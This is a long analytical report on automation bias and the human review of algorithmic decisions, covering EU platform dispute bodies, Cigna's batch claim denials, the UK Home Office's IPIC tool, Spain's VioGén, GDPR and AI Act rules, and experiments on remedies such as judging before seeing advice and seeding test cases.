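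The centre's earlier *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, shows how much the overturn rate depends on who appeals and about what. The centre overturned 70% of decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech, but only 31% of decisions to leave up posts reported as misinformation. Three groups that campaign against hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,900 cases in which the centre reviewed the content. These groups choose cases partly to document failures, so they have little reason to submit posts that the platform handled well.

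A change in the mix of cases probably explains part of the rise from 59% to 74%. By the earlier report, the centre had reviewed only 45 suspected scams that platforms had left up. By the later one, it had reviewed more than 1,000 and found violations in 86% of them, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). The reports also cover six of the same months, so it is hard to tell when the rate changed.

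Platforms also influence the sample, because the centre can usually review a removed post only if the platform hands it over. The centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content in the latest period and received two. When a platform sends nothing, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default. Defaults made up 72% of decisions in the earlier report. Counting them as mistakes would raise that year's overturn rate from 59% to 88%, even though the centre had not reviewed most of the posts.

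Another dispute body, User Rights in Berlin, reported that 84.4% of platform decisions in its concluded cases were unjustified. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that the share was 72.1% in cases with a substantive legal review. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which benefits if people see its work as necessary.

Users currently pay these dispute bodies nothing, while platforms pay them for each dispute, win or lose. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that this rewards quantity over quality. A body known for siding with users would also tend to attract more cases, although there is no evidence here that this has affected any decision.

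The biggest difficulty in judging human reviewers by overturned decisions is that a person may not have made the original decision. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its reviewed cases, but these were mostly about hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all. A blind second review of a random sample, as suggested for Utah's warrants, would give better evidence if it covered only decisions that people had made.

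### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA lets platforms make their first decision about a post automatically. If the user complains, the decision on the complaint cannot be fully automated, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise it. A person therefore tends to get involved after an automated decision has been made, which is the order most likely to cause anchoring.

A second look also helps little if the reviewer has nothing new to consider. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain their appeals or provide evidence. *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding in November 2026. Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. This will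 help users who need to explain that a post was satire, but it will also give dishonest users, or those with a persuasive chatbot, more room to sway the reviewer.

Meta must also let users reach its form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of the 11 to 20 it took before. This will make it easier for honest users to report scams, but also for others to report rivals in bad faith.

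As its main protection against such abuse, the law requires platforms to warn people who often submit manifestly unfounded notices or complaints, and then to stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period. Platforms must also publish how many suspensions they impose for misuse, according to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*. The first reports in a standard format were due in late February 2026.

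A blogger's tally of those reports, *DSA appeals do they work*, counts 1,654,304 suspensions for unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025 and 438 for unfounded notices. YouTube accounted for 92% of the suspensions for complaints. The platforms supplied the numbers and may each define a complaint differently, so the totals are rough. They still suggest that platforms use this power far more against people who appeal than against people who report others.

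One possible reason is that a platform can easily count repeated appeals from one account, while an organised campaign can spread its reports across many accounts. If 1,000 people each send one false notice about the same critic, none of them has sent false notices repeatedly. Many may also use the ordinary form for breaches of the platform's own rules, which the provision on notices of illegal content does not cover. To catch such campaigns, a platform has to look for coordination between accounts, as Meta did with the networks in Vietnam and Russia.

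## Case reports of organisations that steer their own reviewers, and the legal tests for a real review

Unlike an outsider, a reviewer's employer can sway the reviewer without first learning their habits, because it decides how much time the reviewer gets, what the screen shows and which choice takes more work.

### Fifty denials in ten seconds

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, rejected claims. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's software, PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares each billed test with a list of diagnoses that justify it. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes into a batch of denials for a doctor to sign electronically.

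Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. At five minutes each, the denials would have taken about 25,000 hours, the work of about 70 full-time doctors over those two months.

A careful review would also have cost more than it saved. Former executives said an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated in a presentation that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna had been paying every claim for that test without looking at the file, so without batch denials it would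 probably have kept paying rather than review each claim properly.

Cigna responded in July 2023 that the media had misrepresented a process for speeding up payments. In a fuller reply, the company said PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, matches codes without AI, and runs after treatment, so nobody is refused care. Doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna also said its medical directors review the mismatched claims and have no incentive to deny them, and that the savings go to its clients, mainly employers.

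Cigna added that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx. No doctor is involved in those approvals, so the figure can't be used to judge the doctors. That would require knowing how many of the software's proposed denials they refused to sign, which Cigna's reply doesn't include. ProPublica reported that a congressional committee asked Cigna in 2023 for denial counts by doctor and for the number of appeals and reversals.

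Many of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's coverage rules. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. But Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor read the records seven months after the test and found that it had been medically necessary.

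One reversal is little evidence of the error rate, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If 10% of the 300,000 denials were wrong and 5% of the wrongly denied patients appealed, 28,500 wrong denials would stand even if every appeal succeeded.

Patients sued Cigna in California, arguing among other things that their plans promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna replied that its doctors' use of the software met that requirement. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News. He was ruling on whether the case could proceed, a stage at which judges generally assume the allegations are true.

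The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) also went partly in Cigna's favour. The judge found that Cigna had not used PxDx on the claims of three of the six patients, because a Cigna medical officer gave evidence that it hadn't and the patients offered none to the contrary. Even people who sue over an automated denial may not know how the company reached it. The two sides were still gathering evidence when they filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August 2026, and the trial was scheduled for November 2027.

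### Reasons for saying no

The main evidence against Cigna's reviews is their speed, whereas the evidence in a UK case is the design of the screen. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which action officials should consider next. The campaign group Privacy International, which spent a year requesting documents about the tool, reports in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials must explain why if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it. The Guardian reported the same from the training documents, according to EIN, an immigration law information service.

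In the model of blame, writing the explanation takes extra effort, which raises the threshold for overriding the machine. Officials also have longer to change a rejection of a recommendation than an acceptance, so those who accept too quickly have less time to reconsider.

The Home Office could have good reasons for this design. Its developers need to know why officials reject recommendations so they can correct the rules, and an acceptance may start work that is hard to reverse. But the department could also ask officials to explain a random sample of acceptances, which would take little time and show whether they had looked at each case.

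The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the department also said that accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because staff still have to enter it in another system. It said that IPIC suggests which case to work on and never recommends whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International counters that the training materials mention bail conditions and deportations. Both accounts could be accurate, since choosing whose deportation to pursue next is different from ordering it, though the choice still matters a great deal to that person.

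The ICO accepted the department's description without testing how carefully officials reviewed cases, because it was deciding whether the Home Office had to release more documents. The Home Office had argued that migrants could use the rules to make their cases look unimportant. Privacy International replied that knowing what the tool recommends does not reveal how it works. The ICO agreed with the Home Office that disclosure would be likely to help people evade immigration controls, but this prediction is not evidence that anyone had gamed the tool.

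Computer Weekly reported that Privacy International filed a complaint in August 2025, arguing that "design nudges" lead officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. Lawyers for some migrants told Privacy International that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons, which the training material allows. None of this shows how many unsuitable recommendations officials accepted because of the design. The Home Office could find out by requiring a random half of its teams to give reasons for both accepting and rejecting recommendations, then comparing acceptance rates between the two halves.

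### Risk scores that police rarely changed

Spain's VioGén system, which the Interior Ministry introduced in 2007, estimates the risk that someone who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. A police officer answers questions about the case and the software proposes a risk level, which determines how much protection the police provide. Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low. The New York Times reported in 2024 that officers accepted the software's score about 95% of the time.

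The newspaper described the case of Lobna Hemid, who reported her husband in 2022. VioGén rated her risk as low, and he killed her seven weeks later. A judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed found that 55 of the women had received a negligible or low score.

Even a useful risk tool could produce that figure. Suppose the software rates 100,000 women as low risk, and one in 10,000 of them is killed. It rates another 1,000 as high risk, and one in 200 of them is killed. Ten of the 15 deaths will be in the low-risk group, even though women in the high-risk group are 50 times more likely to be killed. The review does show that a low score did not guarantee safety, so officers have reason to look closely before accepting one.

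The ministry describes VioGén as a way to support officers' judgement and direct limited protection to those who need it most. It introduced a revised version in 2025. The evidence of steering is weaker here than in the other two cases. Raising a score commits an officer's colleagues to more work, but the 95% figure can't show whether this discouraged any officers from doing so.

### What a low override rate proves

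Suppose the software scores 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Two officers each review all 1,000 and change 50 scores, so both accept the software's score 95% of the time. The first officer corrects 45 wrong scores and changes five that were right. The second picks 50 scores to change at random, and corrects only two or three wrong ones.

The override rate is more informative when the machine's error rate is known. If the machine is wrong in 20% of cases and reviewers override it in 5%, reviewers let errors through in at least 15% of all cases, even if every override was correct. Without the error rate, a low override rate is little more than a reason to investigate.

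A low rate can also reflect the employer's instructions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a Polish example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The EDPS also reports that staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, processed notices without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

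Reviewers may serve their employer's interests even without such orders. The EDPS cites a study by the European Commission's research centre that ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on AI recommendations about hiring and lending. Some participants received advice from a system designed to reduce discrimination, and others from a system without that aim. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the other one, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. This could weaken any safeguard that relies on an employee to protect outsiders from the employer.

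### Who takes the blame

Critics said that IPIC made rubber-stamping too easy, and the UK government replied that a human remains responsible for each decision (Booth, 2024, *Home Office AI tool may influence immigration decisions, critics say*). The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that this kind of responsibility can be badly misplaced. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

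In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone, and that Uber had done too little to make sure its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had plainly failed to do her job, but the case shows how a worker's failure can draw attention away from an employer that assigned a task people are known to do badly, as Bainbridge had warned decades earlier.

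Cigna's denial letters could have a similar effect. Van Terheyden's letter was signed by a medical director who, according to the company's records, denied about 60,000 claims in one month. He could direct his anger at her, but she had not designed the list used to reject his test.

Elish's argument seems to conflict with the model of blame, in which reviewers follow the machine because part of the blame then falls on it. Both could be right, because reviewers may expect to bear only part of the blame and learn after a failure that they bear all of it. Under the model, reviewers who expected full blame for approving the machine's mistakes would override it more often. That would help only if they also had the time and information to tell which decisions were wrong. A doctor with 1.2 seconds per claim has no time to check, so the only way to avoid blame would be to refuse to sign.

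### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly agreed to it, or another law authorises it with safeguards. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

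The GDPR's rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations have an incentive to avoid it by adding a nominal reviewer. European data protection authorities said in guidance on the regulation that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. Under the guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Cigna's doctors, to whom the GDPR did not apply, had the authority and the medical training, but former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records.

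In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice dealt with another possible gap. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay their debts, and a bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the two companies could have split the process so that neither was answerable for the automated part.

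The German court that referred the SCHUFA case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. A judge applying the ruling has to establish only how heavily the bank's decision depended on the score, not whether its staff were lazy, deferential or right to trust it. A high rate of agreement between staff and score can therefore matter in law, even though it is poor evidence of bias.

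In another 2023 case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers in the UK and Portugal after its software flagged possible fraud. The company said that specialist staff in Kraków had reviewed each case. A lower court accepted this, but the appeal court held that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. Uber maintained that its human review was meaningful.

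This test is more practical than asking what reviewers were thinking, because a court can establish from documents and witnesses who the reviewers were, what they could see and whether they heard from the person affected. But an organisation could still satisfy it on paper by hiring qualified staff and arranging a short call with each driver, while giving the staff no real freedom to disagree. The UK has since written a test of "meaningful human involvement" into its data protection law, which leaves courts and the regulator to work out what "meaningful" requires.

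### Who has to prove it

A driver or loan applicant can rarely prove that a score influenced the person who saw it. In Wisconsin, researchers needed a randomised trial to learn how little the risk tool had influenced the judge. The EDPS recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation would then treat the system as if it made the decisions itself and provide matching safeguards.

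The rules that Colorado adopted in November 2026 also use a presumption, which is that any score the reviewer saw influenced the decision. The person affected therefore does not have to prove what happened in the reviewer's mind. The presumption will sometimes be wrong, since some reviewers ignore scores, but the organisation is much better placed to produce evidence about that. It also gives organisations a reason to keep the score off the screen and to log when reviewers open it.

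State senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 947 in 2026, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the previous version, SB 7, in 2025. Both bills sought to regulate software that employers use to manage workers. Under SB 7, an employer that relied mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone would have had to use a human reviewer, who would gather and consider other information, such as managers' evaluations or interviews with witnesses. Such information gives the reviewer something to compare with the software's score. Without it, a reviewer can do little except agree or guess. The information has to be independent of the score, though, because a manager who has already seen the score might simply repeat it in an evaluation.

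### A duty to be aware of bias

The EU's AI Act instead regulates how companies build and use the system. Article 14 requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, education and policing. The system's provider must enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware" of automation bias. This duty was originally due to apply from August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

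Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they doubt that it will work as written. Their main objection is that the duty about awareness of this bias falls on the provider, when it should fall on the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) instead, or at least as well. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer gets, how tired they are and what happens to those who disagree. Article 26 requires deployers to choose competent reviewers, but the awareness duty does not apply to deployers.

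A hospital might buy scan-reading software with a clear warning about automation bias and then give each radiologist twice as many scans. If Article 14 only requires a notice, the provider would have complied, but the hospital would have made the bias more likely. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the article as requiring measures that reduce the bias, but they expect many providers to just add a notice.

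The experiments give little reason to expect a notice to help much. Skitka's students knew that the flight aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions. The physicians in Qazi's trial did worse with flawed suggestions despite 20 hours of training on AI.

Enforcement is difficult even where everyone agrees on the purpose. To prove automation bias, a regulator would need to know the right decision, which in many cases nobody knows. One wrong approval is also poor evidence, because unbiased reviewers make mistakes too. A regulator could look for a pattern across many decisions, but would still have to distinguish deference from reasonable trust in a good system.

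Laux and Ruschemeier also worry about the opposite error. A provider trying to avoid liability might fill the screen with doubts about the system's output, and reviewers might then reject good recommendations. Someone who loses a loan or a medical treatment this way is harmed just as much as if the system had made the mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards that will accompany the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both companies should be accountable. Such standards would at least let a regulator check whether a company had taken steps known to help, without having to prove bias in any one decision.

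### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend such oversight. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green raises a more basic objection, arguing that all of these policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that most of the research suggests they can't do so reliably.

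He thinks this makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective. An agency that might otherwise have to defend a faulty algorithm can say that a person checks every decision. The public worries less, the agency keeps using the algorithm, and the official who reviewed the decision gets the blame when something goes wrong.

Green instead proposes two stages of institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the task and provide evidence that any planned human review works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval. If an algorithm violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, adding a reviewer would not make it acceptable.

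Green writes about governments, but the proposal could also be applied to a system like Cigna's. The organisation would then have to show, before the first denial, that doctors working at the planned speed could catch wrong denials. A trial with 100 seeded claims would probably settle whether they could within an afternoon.

Green's reading of the research is too pessimistic for some settings. The judge in Wisconsin made better decisions than he or she would have made by following the risk tool, at least if needless cash bail counts as clearly worse than a release followed by a crime. The best tenth of the judges in Angelova's study improved on the tool they overrode. But nobody could have known either result without measuring it, which supports Green's demand for evidence.

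Institutional oversight can also become a formality. An agency with a strong interest in adopting an algorithm would write the justification for it, and the public would depend on that agency for information. The Home Office persuaded the ICO that some details of IPIC had to stay secret to prevent gaming, and an agency could make the same argument to the people reviewing its proposal. An independent body with access to the confidential details would help, though its staff might also face a long queue.

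### Reasons to keep a person in the process

Green does not want governments to let algorithms decide alone. One of the strongest reasons for keeping human review is discretion. Any fixed rule will meet cases its writers did not foresee, and an official can consider circumstances that nobody thought to record. Cigna's second doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency, although the disputed test was how anyone would have found one. The outside doctor could see that the requirement made no sense for a first test.

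People also have an interest in a hearing, where they can learn the case against them and answer it before someone who can change the outcome. The Uber drivers had lacked this. A hearing can bring out facts the software never had, so it can improve decisions even if the reviewer is no better than the machine at weighing the facts on file. It has value even when the result stays the same, because someone who has lost a job or a benefit can reasonably expect another person to listen. The Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a limited form of hearing by barring fully automated decisions on their complaints.

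It is harder to argue for human review on grounds of accountability, because Elish's work shows how easily the wrong person gets blamed. Unlike software, a named official can explain a decision to a court and admit a mistake. But holding the official responsible is fair only if they had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise. The managers who set those conditions should also have to answer for them.

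These arguments support careful review of contested decisions more strongly than they support requiring a human signature on every decision. But a right to a hearing protects only the people who use it, and Cigna expected that 95% of the patients it refused would not appeal. The organisation would have to look for errors in unchallenged decisions itself, for example by having independent reviewers reopen a random sample of them.

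## Trials of ways to make review harder to game

Green's demand for evidence applies to the remedies too. An organisation can make its reviewers judge each case before they see the machine's answer, mix test cases into their work or assign cases at random. Some of these measures have done badly in trials. Most of the trials also measured accuracy when nobody was trying to fool the reviewer, so even a good result shows only that a weakness is smaller.

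### Judging before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes reviewers commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. The teacher in the opening example would read the exercise, record an 8 and only then see the software's 5. This targets anchoring, because the teacher has no number to start from, and it stops the teacher from confirming a mark without looking at the work. But the teacher has to mark every exercise from scratch, so the software saves much less time.

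*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an encouraging early experiment. The researchers showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but in a quarter of the meals it overlooked the right ingredient. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it. The researchers counted all three as forcing, although only answering first requires a commitment. They found no significant difference between the three.

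When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion at once chose the right ingredient to remove 8% of the time, compared with 27% for participants with forcing and 49% for those with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. Across all the meals, however, the two groups with AI did about equally well, at 56% and 57%, so the forced participants must have done slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% against 72%. Forcing seems to have made them less willing to follow the AI in general, as well as better at noticing its mistakes.

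Later results conflict. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers resisted misleading advice better if they had judged the scenario first. It also notes that people may feel committed to their first answer and then reject good advice. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods failed especially among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

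*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of seeing an AI's suggestion first, with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. Each person judged 12 images of skin conditions twice, once with the AI's suggestion and once without, and the researchers randomly chose which came first. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's own department, Columbia DBMI, Xu said that people who saw the AI's suggestion first became more deferential, and that this was visible "even among physicians".

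The figures in the 2025 preprint are less clear. Xu and colleagues called people deferential if they misjudged every image that the AI misjudged. When the AI's answer came first, the share of deferential people rose by about 8 percentage points among the public, which could be chance, and by 19 points among physicians who read a language model's explanations. The order did not affect final accuracy in either group.

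The measure can also count ordinary errors as deference. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was the right diagnosis only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI would get two difficult images wrong 78% of the time, and would count as deferential if those were the two on which the AI was wrong. Difficulty should affect both orders equally, so the comparison has some value, but it is weak evidence of what the physicians were thinking.

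A less demanding variant shows reviewers the advice only when it contradicts their decision. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people decided whether two faces matched, then saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. When the AI was wrong, 74% of their first answers were right, and they kept 84% of those after seeing the AI disagree, so they ended up right in about 62% of these cases. They followed the AI less than people who saw its advice in the usual way, but overall performance did not differ significantly.

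### Physicians whose AI kept getting worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial in which 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but in the trial it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. As a further sign of a malfunction, each of the last ten sounds came with a picture of a different recording.

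Half of the physicians saw the AI's verdict first. The other half gave their own classification, then saw the verdict and could change their minds. Requiring physicians to classify first did not improve performance overall. In the last block, the group that classified first was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's verdict first.

That gap is uncertain because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from 2 points in favour of forcing to 27 points against it. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence that forcing did not help than that it did harm.

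The remedy failed when the forced physicians revised their first answers. Their unaided accuracy held steady through all four blocks, but their final accuracy fell. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so any physician who switched to its verdict gave up a right answer. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

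One likely reason the result differs from the meal experiment is that forcing makes reviewers look at the evidence, which helps if they can then see the mistake. In the meal experiment, the AI had overlooked an ingredient that was visible in the picture. A faint heart murmur is harder to settle by listening again. Forcing addresses what Jovchevski and colleagues call the weak form of automation bias, in which the reviewer never consults the evidence, but these physicians had consulted it and still deferred to the AI.

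Forcing may even have encouraged some of that deference. The physicians' confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were as accurate as before. A physician who records "normal" and then sees "abnormal" from a supposedly 96% accurate system has a new reason to doubt their own hearing. Schlicker and colleagues offer a similar explanation but call it tentative.

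The experiments also differed in the AI's error rate. Buçinca and colleagues kept it at 25%, while Schlicker and colleagues raised it to 100%, far more than a hospital would tolerate for long. The mismatched pictures may have confused physicians in the forced group more, because they reviewed each recording both before and after seeing the AI's verdict. The trial cannot separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of the AI's errors.

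An organisation could protect the reviewer's first judgement by not letting the reviewer revise it. If the physician and the AI disagreed, a second physician would decide without seeing either answer. Neither experiment tested this, and it would take more staff. It also would not help when the case itself misleads the reviewer. For example, a padded essay can impress a teacher who has never seen the software's mark.

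### A warning light for each recommendation

After their trial of flawed ChatGPT suggestions, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations.

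The other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, so that physicians knew roughly how far to trust it. The second was a rating of the recommendation in front of them, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the scores of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

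The light is meant for reviewers who know that the machine makes mistakes but can't tell where. A general warning doesn't solve that problem, and it didn't for Skitka's students. General warnings may still help, since *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that they made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias.

The cues that Qazi and colleagues call a nudge also carry information. Three other models had in effect checked the recommendation, and a physician could score higher just by obeying the light. To test for this, a further trial could show misleading lights to some physicians. If the cues make them think harder, physicians should catch some errors even under a green light. If they merely obey, they will catch fewer errors than they would with no light.

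The remedy adds three model runs per case, which cost little compared with paying a physician for their time. Its main risk is that language models make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 recommendations are wrong and the light gives a warning on 70 of them. The other 30 reach the physician with apparent approval from three more systems, which gives the physician less reason to check them. The researchers wrote the errors used in the trial, and other models may spot these more easily than errors that models make naturally.

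Someone outside the organisation could game the light too. An applicant with access to similar models could reword a claim until all the models rated it highly, much as students can reword essays to get past AI detectors.

### Replacing the score with a yes or no

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, improved decisions by giving reviewers less information. They recruited 149 American loan specialists to approve or refuse past loan applications, for which the records showed whether the borrower had repaid on time. Each specialist made ten decisions without AI and ten with an AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, from 0 to 100. For the other 30 decisions, the specialist saw only whether the estimate was above a cut-off of 30, 50 or 70.

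| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and full score | 70% |
| Application and yes or no at 30 | 69% |
| Application and yes or no at 50 | 74% |
| Application and yes or no at 70 | 67% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the AI would have been right 82% of the time. The cut-off at 50 closed about a third of the accuracy gap between showing the full score and always following the AI. It also saved about three seconds per decision. The accuracy gain disappeared when the cut-off was badly placed, so simplifying the score did not help by itself.

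The specialists gave the AI too little weight. One who disliked an application might overrule a score of 55 but hesitate to overrule a plain yes, which could also mean a score of 95. The message made the specialists follow the AI more, which improved their decisions because the AI had all the information they had. The same change could make decisions worse if reviewers already defer too much or know something the AI doesn't.

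The right cut-off also depends on the cost of each mistake. Specialists in the experiment earned the same for correct approvals and correct refusals, so a cut-off of 50 worked. If a bad loan cost the lender four times as much as turning away a good borrower, the cut-off should be 80, using the same formula as for the override threshold in the model of blame. An organisation that wanted more refusals could raise the cut-off further without changing the AI.

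Showing specialists a yes or no instead of a score gives borderline applicants a stronger reason to exaggerate. Raising a score from 49 to 51 would hardly influence a specialist who saw the number, but it changes a no to a yes. The experiment used past applications, so applicants could not respond in this way.

Dreyfuss and Hoong also randomly varied whether specialists saw the AI's output before or after the application, and whether they had to state a judgement in between. Neither systematically affected their decisions. The AI's output came first in only a tenth of cases, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the result adds to the doubts about forcing.

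### Test cases hidden in real work

Baggage screening has long used seeded items, the known cases mixed into reviewers' ordinary work, under the name threat image projection. Software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A message then tells the officer that it was a test if they report the weapon, or that they missed it if they let the bag through.

Exam boards that mark on screen do something similar. Senior examiners agree on a mark for a script, and the software mixes copies into other examiners' ordinary work. If an examiner's marks differ too much from the agreed ones, the board can stop that examiner from marking until a supervisor has intervened.

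To test a reviewer of automated decisions, the organisation would insert wrong recommendations into the reviewer's cases and measure what share the reviewer catches. An override rate cannot show this. The test needs a fair number of inserted errors. If a reviewer catches 32 of 100, the true rate is probably between 24% and 42%. If the reviewer catches three of ten, it could be from about 10% to 60%.

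The known answer may be open to dispute. In 2018, Ofqual used seeded scripts to estimate how often candidates receive the grade that senior examiners would have given. The estimate was about 96% for one mathematics qualification but 52% for one covering English language and literature. An examiner who scores low on seeded essays may therefore be disagreeing with the senior examiners rather than marking carelessly.

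Seeded errors can also counter the effect of rarity. In the earlier signal detection example, 50 of 1,000 decisions were wrong, and a careful reviewer caught only 16 of them because errors were rare. If the organisation adds 100 seeded errors, errors make up about 14% of the queue. The reviewer's ability stays the same, but the reviewer lowers the threshold for objecting and catches about 27 of the 50 real errors. Mistaken objections rise from about 6 to 26, and the reviewer has 10% more cases to read.

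Epping and colleagues' field experiment on a medical labelling platform supports both halves of that prediction. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a good threshold when targets became rare again. Both experiments involved searching images, and neither included anyone who wanted an error to get through.

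All of this depends on reviewers not recognising the tests. A pasted weapon may have edges that are too sharp, or a seeded claim may lack the usual clutter of a real file. A reviewer who can spot the tests will catch all 100 seeded errors, so the manager will see a perfect record, but the reviewer will go back to the old threshold for everything else and again catch about 16 of the 50 real errors. Punishing missed tests gives reviewers a reason to learn what the tests look like. This is easier when the stock of test cases is small, especially if a message identifies each one afterwards.

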